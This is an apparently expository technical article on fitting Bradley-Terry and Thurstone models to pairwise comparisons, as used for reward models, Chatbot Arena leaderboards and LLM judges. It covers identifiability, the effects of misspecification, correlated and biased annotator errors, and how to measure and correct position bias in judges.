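# Recovering preferences from pairwise comparisons when annotation errors are biased or correlated

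## What pairwise comparisons can recover, and what the guarantees assume

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by having people judge which of two items is better, then using a statistical method to turn many such judgments into a score for each item. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, and it is now also used in sports rankings, market research, search engines and artificial intelligence. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to score essays consistently out of 100. Although a comparison gives at most one bit of information and a rating can give more, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the error in the recovered scores shrinks at the same rate under both methods, apart from a constant factor. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy a single judgment of each kind is.

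AI developers use pairwise comparisons to train reward models and to rank chatbots. A reward model is a program that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score for quality. Developers fit it to human verdicts, then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Rankings can come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed a log of 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models. Where human votes are too slow or too expensive, developers ask a large language model, called an LLM judge, to pick the better answer. The leaderboard mathematics is the same in either case, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) defines a vote as a choice between two answers by "a human or judge".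 The word "annotator" covers both humans and LLM judges.

In each task, the developer has a set of pairwise judgments and wants a score for each answer or model. Whether the judgments determine those scores depends on the kinds of errors annotators make.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual route from verdicts to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had used it for tournament results in 1929). Each item i has a latent score s_i, an unobserved number that stands for how good it is, and

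P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. An equivalent statement is that the log-odds of i beating j, meaning ln(p / (1 − p)) for a win probability p, equal the difference between the two scores. (Thurstone's model of 1927 puts the bell curve in place of σ.)

Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have latent scores 1, 0.5 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, and B beats C equally often because the gap is the same. A beats C with probability σ(1), about 73%, so the worst answer still beats the best in about 27% of votes. Log-odds add along a chain (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), so the first two probabilities determine the third, even if A and C are never compared directly. This strong assumption allows 129 scores to replace 8,256 separate win probabilities for the 129 models on the Arena log.

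Analysts estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Suppose annotators judge each pair 1,000 times, and A beats B 622 times, B beats C 622 times and A beats C 731 times. The likelihood is then highest when A scores almost exactly 0.5 above B, and B almost exactly 0.5 above C. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit the verdicts just as well as 101, 100.5 and 100, because both sets imply the same probabilities. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here the gaps are identifiable but the overall level is not, so analysts fix the level by convention. Some make the scores sum to zero. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena rescales its scores and fixes one reference model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114.

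### The recovery guarantee

If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, are independent of one another, and link all the items, then the maximum likelihood scores converge on the true ones, up to that constant, as the number of comparisons on every compared pair grows. The items are linked if a chain of compared pairs connects any item to any other. Annotators don't need to compare every pair, since under the model the log-odds for a missing pair are the sum of the log-odds along a chain connecting its two items.

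That last step depends heavily on the formula. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under weaker models, which keep an underlying order among the items but drop the score formula, a linked graph is no longer enough for recovery, even with infinite data.

Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the comparison graph splits into two disconnected pieces, no amount of data within the pieces can rank an item in one against an item in the other. Even when the graph is connected, a finite sample can fail to produce finite scores. If A wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as A's score increases, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the items into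 two nonempty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

### What slows recovery down

Convergence in the limit is little comfort to someone with a budget, and two things decide how fast it comes.

The number of comparisons needed depends first on the margin between scores. Two nearly equal answers beat each other nearly equally often, and telling 52% from 50% takes many votes. With direct comparisons only, it takes about 70 to put the estimated gap two standard errors clear of zero when the true gap is 0.5, and about 1,600 when it is 0.1. The requirement grows as one over the gap squared, whatever the method. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to pick the best K items from a long list. The number of comparisons needed there grows with the inverse square of the gap between the last item in and the first item out,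 and the paper cites a lower bound under which no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Very large gaps cause a milder problem. The order is obvious, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate because almost every vote goes the same way. At a gap of 4, one comparison gives about a fourteenth as much information about the gap as it would at a gap of 0.

Accuracy also depends on how well the comparisons link the items. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats each comparison as a wire with one unit of resistance between the two items. The error in the estimated gap between two items then scales with the square root of the resistance between them, plus a remainder that shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected. Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times. The resistance from A to C is 1/100 + 1/100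 = 1/50. Adding 100 direct comparisons of A with C lowers it to 1/150, so 50% more data cuts the resistance by two thirds.

The choice of which pairs to compare matters more as the number of items grows. For d items and n comparisons, Shah and colleagues put the total squared error at around d²/n when annotators compare every pair equally often, or when they compare everything with one common item. When the comparisons form a chain, or two dense clusters linked by a single pair, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n. With 100 items, that is 100 times as large, ignoring constants. Real data look more like the clusters. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) gives the example of chess players, who mostly meet opponents from their own country. It also notes that extra comparisons in one part of the network can worsen a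 measure of connectedness on which some ranking algorithms depend, so more data may hurt unless the analyst reweights it. Han and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood estimates still converge, however uneven the rest of the design is, so long as the scores stay within a bounded range and every pair has some modest minimum chance of being compared.

In reward modeling, hardly any answer appears more than once, so answers have to be linked through the features they share. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define connectivity for this case. Roughly, it is high when any two scoring functions that disagree on the test comparisons must also disagree on the training comparisons, so that the training data can distinguish them. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets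 and tested all the models on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins and still outperforms the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the theory. But this is weak evidence, because there are only four datasets, the evaluation favors one of them, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with a quarter of its connectivity.

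### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

All of this supposes that the verdicts really follow a Bradley-Terry model. If they do not, maximum likelihood still returns a score for every item, and nothing in the output need look amiss. Pukdee and colleagues prove what those scores are. Write p_ij for the true probability that annotators prefer i to j, and w_ij for the share of all comparisons that fall on that pair. Up to constants, the quantity that the fit minimises is

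Σ w_ij · KL( p_ij ‖ σ(s_i − s_j) ).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true win probability p and a fitted one q, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The fit therefore returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the truth, with each pair's divergence weighted by how often annotators compared that pair. If the truth is a Bradley-Terry model, the divergence can be zero for every pair at once, so the weights don't affect the result. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the weights determine the trade-off.

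A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. The majority preferences consistently rank A first, B second, and C third. But no set of scores fits these percentages, because B beats C more often than A does, yet usually loses to A. We set C's score at 0, assume unlimited data, and vary only the mix of pairs.

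| Share of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Score of A | Score of B | Fitted P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.02 | 0.69 | 58% |
| a third each | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.61 | 1.10 | 38% |

A ranks first, tied or second depending on which pairs the annotators see, even though their preferences stay the same. In the last row, the fit gives A a 38% chance of winning a comparison that it actually wins 60% of the time. More votes would only make these same estimates more precise.

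*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) removes the weights by defining scores with an unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, so the mix of pairs no longer matters once there is enough data on each pair. In the example, this puts B ahead of A by only about 0.06, whatever the mix. This answer is more stable but hardly more correct, since no true scores exist for it to match. The analyst has chosen to count all pairs equally, whereas before their weights depended on how they were sampled.

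Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on two synthetic sets of preferences. One followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the other was altered to depart from it without changing the closest Bradley-Terry scores. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones.

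On Chatbot Arena, real votes depart from the model measurably but not wildly. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their records against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Across the whole log, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as the scores predict. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it does change the odds between closely related models, which a laboratory uses to judge whether a new version beats the old one.

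Pukdee and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for reward models based on how the data were produced. If the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the resulting preferences exactly. There is reason to doubt that this holds when someone produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

### The assumptions

A wrong score formula is one way to lose the guarantee. The annotators' errors offer several more, and the guarantee rules them out by assumption, often without saying so:

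- Display order has no effect. The chance that A beats B must be the same whichever of them the annotator sees first. Shah and colleagues write this into their definition of the model, and LLM judges often violate it. An analyst can add a term for order, as statisticians have done since the 1970s and as *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data-science agents, does now.
- Presentation has no effect apart from quality. Length, headings and bullet points must not sway the annotator in their own right. Chatbot Arena offers a "style control" that adds such features to the model as presentation covariates, meaning measurable properties of an answer that may move votes independently of how good it is.
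- The flip rate is constant. A flip is a recorded preference that is the reverse of the true one, through a slip or a misreading. The plain model has no flips beyond its own upsets, and the simplest corrections suppose that they strike every comparison with equal probability, easy or hard.
- Comparisons are independent. Each verdict must be a fresh draw. Bakshi and colleagues found the 2024 Arena votes to vary 1.71 times as much as independent draws from the fitted model would, which makes honest error bars about 30% wider than the textbook ones. (Some of the excess may be misfit and not dependence.)
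- Annotators are independent. When several of them judge the same pair, a majority vote helps only to the extent that their mistakes do not coincide. The technical name is conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error says nothing about another's. Ten judges with the same blind spot are worth little more than one.

### Random error, bias and disagreement

These failures differ mainly in whether more data helps. In the earlier example, answers B and C have a true gap of 0.5, so B should win 62% of votes. Random error makes the observed share vary around 62%, but it shrinks as votes accumulate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 votes and half a point after 10,000.

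Now suppose that C is the longer answer and that annotators unintentionally add 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. B's log-odds drop from 0.5 to −0.1, and its expected share drops to 47.5%. After 100 votes, the result is still unclear. After 10,000, the observed share is about five standard errors below one half, and the analyst confidently concludes that C is better. More votes of the same kind leave the bias in place while removing the analyst's doubt. If C is the longer answer in every comparison, the analyst can't subtract the bias afterwards, because a quality gap of 0.5 with a length bonus of 0.6 produces the same votes as a quality gap of −0.1 with no bonus. The quality gap is therefore not identifiable without other information, such as comparisons at matched length or a few verdicts from a source that the analyst trusts.

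People can also disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose 60 people in 100 firmly prefer A to B and the other 40 firmly prefer B. The pooled votes are 60% for A, the same as if everyone were unsure and chose A with probability 0.6. One vote per person can't distinguish these two cases, but asking each person twice would, because firm voters always repeat their answer, while unsure voters repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

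Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) base their case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* on consistency checks of this sort. They argue that disagreement is mostly random error when annotators share an understanding of the question, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but contested questions of value often do not, and some annotators have no settled view on them to report. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13 points out of 100. Purely random error would have averaged out, so the inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in some direction. These annotators might also hold different opinions from everyone else, in which case the filter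 removes real opinions as well as noise. Consistency checks also miss stable differences in how annotators interpret the question. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check while answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as "supportive".

Treating disagreement as noise can make a fitted model contradict a preference that everyone shares. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates two groups of voters, 60% and 40% of the population, who disagree on much but both prefer one particular option to another. A single Bradley-Terry model fit to the pooled votes, with scores restricted to a weighted sum of two features, reverses that shared preference. It does so more reliably as the number of comparisons per pair increases from 5 to 2,000. This example is constructed, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a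 family of reward models, reports a related problem in practice. When pairs expressing opposite preferences were mixed, the models tended to pick up spurious cues such as pure text format.

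## Thurstone's model of 1927: correlated and unequal errors within one comparison

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the worse item wins, but it does not explain why this happens. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone had offered an explanation 25 years earlier in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. A person comparing two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment, so the worse item wins when it seems unusually good or the other seems unusually bad. Thurstone had in mind handwriting samples, shades of gray and lifted weights, but the account applies equally well to two chatbot answers.

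### The law of comparative judgment

The impressions that item 1 makes follow a bell curve around its latent score S1, and those of item 2 follow one around S2. The difference between two such impressions also follows a bell curve, with mean S1 − S2 and variance σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2. Item 1 wins whenever the difference is positive. Solving for the gap in scores gives Thurstone's law:

S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

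- S1 and S2 are the latent scores, the centers of the two bell curves.
- x12 is the observed share of wins for item 1, converted to standard deviations of a bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1 for 84%, and negative when item 1 loses more often than it wins.
- σ1 and σ2 are the spreads, meaning the standard deviations of each item's impressions. An ambiguous item has a large spread.
- r is the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison.

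Thurstone gave one reason for r to be positive and one for it to be negative. A judge in a generous mood sees both handwriting samples as better than usual, so the two impressions rise together. But an unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse, as a gray patch looks darker next to a white one.

Suppose the true gap is 1 and both spreads are 1. Only r varies:

| r | Standard deviation of the difference | x12 | Share of wins for the better item |
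|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 99% |

The better item wins a majority in every row, and no choice of spreads or correlation could change that. The square root is positive, so x12 always has the same sign as S1 − S2. This is the big difference from a bias such as a preference for longer answers, which moves the center of the bell curve and can hand the majority to the worse item. (The argument does need the difference between impressions to be symmetric around its mean, as it is for bell curves.)

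Positive correlation helps, because a mood that lifts both impressions cancels out of the comparison. With a gap of 0.1, the expected majority is two standard errors above one half after about 1,250 votes when r is 0, and after about 625 when r is 0.5.

The correlation does undermine the measurement of distance. A share of 76% implies a gap of 1 if r is 0, but only 0.71 if r is 0.5, and the analyst can't tell from the share alone which gap is right.

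### Why Case V was needed

The full form of Thurstone's law, which he called Case I, has more unknowns than observed shares. Ten items form 45 pairs, so the analyst observes 45 shares. Each pair may have its own correlation, which gives 45 unknowns. Fixing one item's score as the zero point and its spread as the unit leaves nine scores and nine spreads to estimate, for a total of 63 unknowns.

Thurstone therefore set out a series of simplifications. If r is the same for every pair, the count of unknowns falls to 2n − 1 for n items, and five items are enough: they give ten shares for nine unknowns. Case II keeps the full equation but replaces one observer who judges each pair many times with a group of people who each judge it once. Thurstone thought this safe so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Case III sets r to zero. Case IV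 adds that the spreads are similar, which turns the awkward square root into a simple sum, S1 − S2 = 0.707 · x12 · (σ1 + σ2). Case V makes all the spreads equal, leaving

S1 − S2 = 1.414 · σ · x12.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. He expected Case IV to prove the most useful. But Case V became more popular because it is easy to compute, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which adds that the Bradley-Terry model gives nearly identical estimates. Each model uses a single curve to convert gaps into probabilities for all pairs, so unequal spreads and correlations are a problem for both.

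### Equal correlations only change the unit

In a three-part paper, the statistician Frederick Mosteller worked out how much the simplifications matter. The first part, *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951), showed that Case V requires the correlation to be the same for every pair, but not to be zero.

The proof is short. Give all items the spread σ and all pairs the correlation r. The variance of the difference is then σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 − r), and the law becomes

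S_i − S_j = x_ij · σ√(2(1 − r)).

The factor after x_ij is the same for every pair. Since the scale has no natural unit, the analyst can choose one that makes this factor equal 1. Each gap is then x_ij, and the correlation no longer appears in the equation.

If three items have scores 0, 1 and 2.5, and σ is 1, the gaps between neighboring items are 1 and 1.5. With r = 0, the values of x for these gaps are 0.71 and 1.06. With r = 0.5, they are 1 and 1.5. An analyst who wrongly assumes r = 0 in the second case multiplies by 1.414 and reports gaps of 1.41 and 2.12. Both are 41% too large, but their ratio is still 1.5.

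Mosteller called this "a great easing of conditions". He remarked that one can easily imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but that it is hard to imagine all the correlations being zero.

When correlations differ a lot between pairs, Case V can exaggerate the distance between similar items. Suppose A, B and C have scores 1, 0.5 and 0 and spreads of 1. A and B are close variants with a correlation of 0.8, while C is uncorrelated with both. A then beats B 79% of the time but beats C, which is worse than B, only 76% of the time. B beats C 64% of the time. Case V, fitted by least squares, gets the order right but puts A 0.91 above B and B 0.29 above C, although both true gaps are 0.5.

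This may partly explain why Bakshi and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. An error correlation of roughly 0.47 between versions of a model, and zero between unrelated models, would produce about that ratio. Other explanations would also fit it.

### One item with an unusual spread

Unequal spreads also distort the distances that Case V estimates. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three items where B beats A and C beats B, each 71% of the time. The gap between B and C is two-thirds of the gap between A and B because the spreads differ, but Case V would make the two gaps equal.

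Mosteller's second part covers the case where one item has an unusual spread and the rest are alike. Case V then misplaces that item but spaces all the others correctly. The usual method converts every share into x_ij and scores each item by averaging its x values against all the items, counting zero against itself. Two ordinary items face the same opponents with the same spreads, so the gap between their averages is their true gap times a constant that is the same for every such pair. The odd item has a different standard deviation in all its comparisons. If its spread is large, its wins and losses are all less decisive than they would be with an ordinary spread, and its average moves toward the middle.

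For uncorrelated impressions, write σ for the ordinary spread and τ for the odd one, with a = 1/√(2σ²) and b = 1/√(σ² + τ²). Measured in the units of the other items, the odd item's distance from their mean is multiplied by nb / ((n − 1)a + b). With five items, σ = 1 and τ = 3, the multiplier is 0.50:

| Item | True score | Spread | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
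| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 1.38 |

(The fitted scores are rescaled so that A and D match their true values.) E is the best item and beats each of the others in a majority of votes, including 56% against D, but the fit ranks it second. E beats A only 74% of the time, while D beats A 86% of the time, and E's weaker record against poor opponents lowers its fitted score. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks D above E here, because it ranks items by total wins when every pair has equally many comparisons, and D wins 67% of its comparisons to E's 65%.

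So the guarantee about majorities holds for single pairs but not for a ranking fitted to many pairs. Such a ranking could misplace an answer that impresses some readers and annoys others, even with unlimited votes.

### Can the votes reveal the spreads and correlations?

With enough items, an analyst can estimate unequal spreads from the shares alone if the correlations are equal. *A Least Squares Solution for Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons* (Gulliksen, 1951) gives a method. If the correlations also vary, the shares are not enough, and Mosteller calls the problem "hopeless" in his third part.

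When the same people judge all the pairs, the analyst can also see which votes go together. If people who choose Barcelona over London also tend to choose Milan over London, their impressions of Barcelona and Milan may be correlated. But some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data of this kind. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example with three items. In one version, the impressions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and two of the three correlations are positive (about 0.12 and 0.27). In both versions, the difference between any two impressions has a variance of 2, and the correlations between differences are the same. People report only differences, so no set of comparisons could distinguish the two versions. Finding that Case V fits therefore doesn't show that the impressions are uncorrelated.

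Data can still rule out Case V. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (2005), asked 294 Spanish students to choose between seven compact cars in all 21 pairs. A model with uncorrelated impressions, which already allowed unequal spreads, fitted badly. Its chi-square statistic was 431 on 218 degrees of freedom, whereas a well-fitting model's statistic should be close to its degrees of freedom. Letting the correlations vary reduced the statistic to 182 on 204. The order of the cars changed little between the models. Cattelan reports the same for 303 Vienna students who compared six universities. The estimated correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.72, but the ranking was identical to the simple model's. These results are reassuring, though both studies had few items and asked everyone about every pair.

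### The test of fit and its flaw

Mosteller's third part gave analysts a way to check Case V against their own data. The analyst fits the scores, works out the share that they predict for each pair, and compares it with the observed share. To put all pairs on an equal footing, the test converts each share p into an angle, θ = arcsin √p, whose sampling variance is about 821/n in squared degrees whatever the value of p, where n is the number of votes on each pair. The test statistic is

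χ² = n · Σ(θ_fitted − θ_observed)² / 821,

with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for k items. A large value counts against the model.

Mosteller tried it on the 1948 American League baseball season, treating the eight teams as items and their games as comparisons. The statistic came to 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, a good fit. Other baseball data usually fitted too well. One suggested reason was that each pair's record mixes home and away games. If a team has a 25% chance of winning each game in one setting and a 75% chance in the other, the variance of its total wins is a quarter lower than if it had a 50% chance in every game.

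The test is also weak in small samples. With three closely matched items and 48 votes per pair, it rejects the model only about one time in six even when one share is 12.5 percentage points away from the value the model requires. It is also unlikely to detect that one item's spread differs from the others if that item is near the middle of the scale. Missing this difference has little effect on the item's position, since an item exactly at the mean of the others stays there whatever its spread.

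Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, raised the more basic objection that Mosteller's formula treats the errors in the observed shares as independent. In most experiments the same people judge every pair, and their tastes differ. If a sample happens to include too many admirers of London, London's share is too high in all its comparisons. Fitting the model then gives London a higher score, which leaves smaller errors than the formula predicts, so the test accepts Case V too readily.

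A simple case shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose each person has a fixed order of preference among three equally popular items, and all six orders are equally common. An item's lead over another is its share of the votes between them minus one half. For items this close in popularity, Case V requires A's lead over B plus B's lead over C to equal A's lead over C, and the test measures the discrepancy. A person with a consistent order contributes +½ or −½ to it, while someone who votes in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) contributes +3/2 or −3/2. If each person's votes were independent, a quarter of people would vote in circles, and the variance would be ¾ per person. Consistent people never vote in circles, so the true variance is ¼, and χ² averages a third of what it would with independent votes.

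With 48 such people, a test designed to reject a correct model one time in 20 rejects it less than one time in 1,000. The test detects the 12.5-point departure about one time in 20, down from one in six. Real annotators are less consistent than these people, so the effect on real data will usually be smaller.

Bock derived limits on the size of the effect, which make a valid test possible in some cases. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by giving each comparison to a different person, which makes the votes independent. But the data then have no information about which preferences go together, so the analyst can't estimate the correlations.

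## Language-model judges that favour the first or second answer

An LLM judge with position bias favours either the first or the second answer in its prompt. This bias can give the worse answer a majority of votes, which the errors in Thurstone's model never do.

Researchers detect the bias by asking the judge to compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, its verdict depends on the order, not the answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used this check in 2023 when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. They recorded how often a judge's choice stayed the same after the swap, and counted the pair as a tie when it changed.

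### Scoring a swap test

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. The study scored each judge in three ways:

- Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that match the judge's most common one when it sees an identical prompt several times. The study used three repeats, for which a coin flip between two options would score 0.75 on average. The most capable judges scored above 0.95, so their position bias is not just random variation.
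- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 (always the first slot) through 0 (no net lean) to 1 (always the second). The published formula looks complicated, but it simplifies to the share of pairs on which the judge leans to the second slot minus the share on which it leans to the first.

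| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 66% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice on 77% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and it favoured the second answer in nearly all of those cases. The direction of the bias also depends on the task: Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second answer on MT-Bench but slightly favoured the first on DevBench. In a regression, the judge, the task, the competing models and the gap in quality all helped to predict the bias, but the length of the prompt and answers hardly helped.

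Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the human-preferred answer comes first minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. Apart from a correction for random variation, this is preference fairness with the sign reversed. Suppose a judge picks the human-preferred answer in both orders on 45% of pairs, the other answer in both orders on 15%, the first slot twice on 30% and the second slot twice on 10%. Its accuracy is 75% when the human-preferred answer comes first and 55% when it comes second. The difference of 20 points equals 30 minus 10, and it would be the same if the human labels were all wrong. The correction accounts for verdicts that reverse at random. If a fraction q of them do so in each order, the measured bias is 1 − 2q times the true one, so Wei and colleagues divide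 by that factor.

Some judges give graded verdicts, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes these from +2 (first answer much better) to −2 (second answer much better). It splits the verdicts from before and after the answers are swapped into a part that follows the answer and a part that stays with the slot. If a judge gives +2, then +1 after the swap, the slot part is the average, 1.5, and the answer part is half the difference, 0.5. Two of three judges had a small bias toward the second slot. The third had a larger bias toward the first slot, which dominated its verdicts.

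### How large the bias is

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) gathered over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, 18 open-weight models and three commercial ones. Every judge saw every comparison in both orders. About 322,000 of the verdicts concern Chatbot Arena answers, and the rest come from MT-Bench and PandaLM, a benchmark used here to compare five smaller models. The estimated position effects differ widely between judges in size and direction.

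Other studies from 2026 also find large effects in some judges:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs.
- In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges picked the first answer 61–66% of the time, and the swap changed the winner in 30–36% of decisive comparisons.
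- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare news summaries of matched length without allowing ties. The judges picked the same slot twice on 24% to 53% of pairs.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of summaries. The judge chose the second slot twice in 794 of them and the first slot twice in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such results, with a much weaker lean to the second slot.

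*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) reports an exception to position bias. Six models compared texts such as slogans, short poems and academic abstracts, and their error rates were similar whether the better text came first or second. An analyst has to measure the bias for each judge, because some have almost no net bias while it accounts for nearly all the errors of others.

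### A model with an order term

The usual correction adds one number, b, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of i beating j = s_i − s_j + b if i comes first,

log-odds of i beating j = s_i − s_j − b if i comes second.

A positive b favours the first answer, and a negative b favours the second. Cai and colleagues give each judge its own b and its own scores. They trace the order term to a 1977 paper by the statisticians R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver, who multiplied the odds by a constant, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the log-odds. Sports analysts model home advantage the same way.

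Take answers A and B with latent scores 1 and 0.5, and a judge with b = 1. When A comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and it wins 82% of the time. When A comes second, its log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it wins 38% of the time. Although A is the better answer, it needs to come first in at least 28% of the comparisons to win a majority.

### How display order can reverse a ranking

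Now add a third model, C, with a score of 0. Suppose C is the oldest of the three and A the newest, and the evaluation script always shows the older model first. With b = 1:

- A against B: B comes first, and A wins 38%.
- B against C: C comes first, and B wins 38%.
- A against C: C comes first, and A wins 50%.

If all three pairs have the same number of comparisons, a plain Bradley-Terry fit scores C at 0.16, B at 0 and A at −0.16. This ranking is backwards, and it stays backwards until the newer model comes first in about 15% of the comparisons.

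This can also happen in real evaluations. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* compares ratings fitted using only one display order of the answers with ratings fitted using both. Using a single order shifted the ratings of some leading models by more than 100 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, so a shift of that size is enough to make two equal models look clearly different.

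### When the data determine b

An order term helps only if the data can separate b from the scores. Proposition 1 of *DIAL* gives the exact condition, and a corollary restates it in terms of cycles, which are closed chains of comparisons. A cycle's total is the number of steps from the item that came first to the item that came second, minus the number of steps in the other direction. If the comparisons link all the items, b and the scores are identifiable exactly when at least one cycle has a nonzero total.

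The simplest such cycle is a pair shown to the judge in both orders. It goes from A to B through the comparison where A came first, then back to A through the one where B came first. Each step counts as +1, for a total of 2. In the example, A's log-odds are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when B does. Their average is the true gap, 0.5, and half their difference is b, which is 1.

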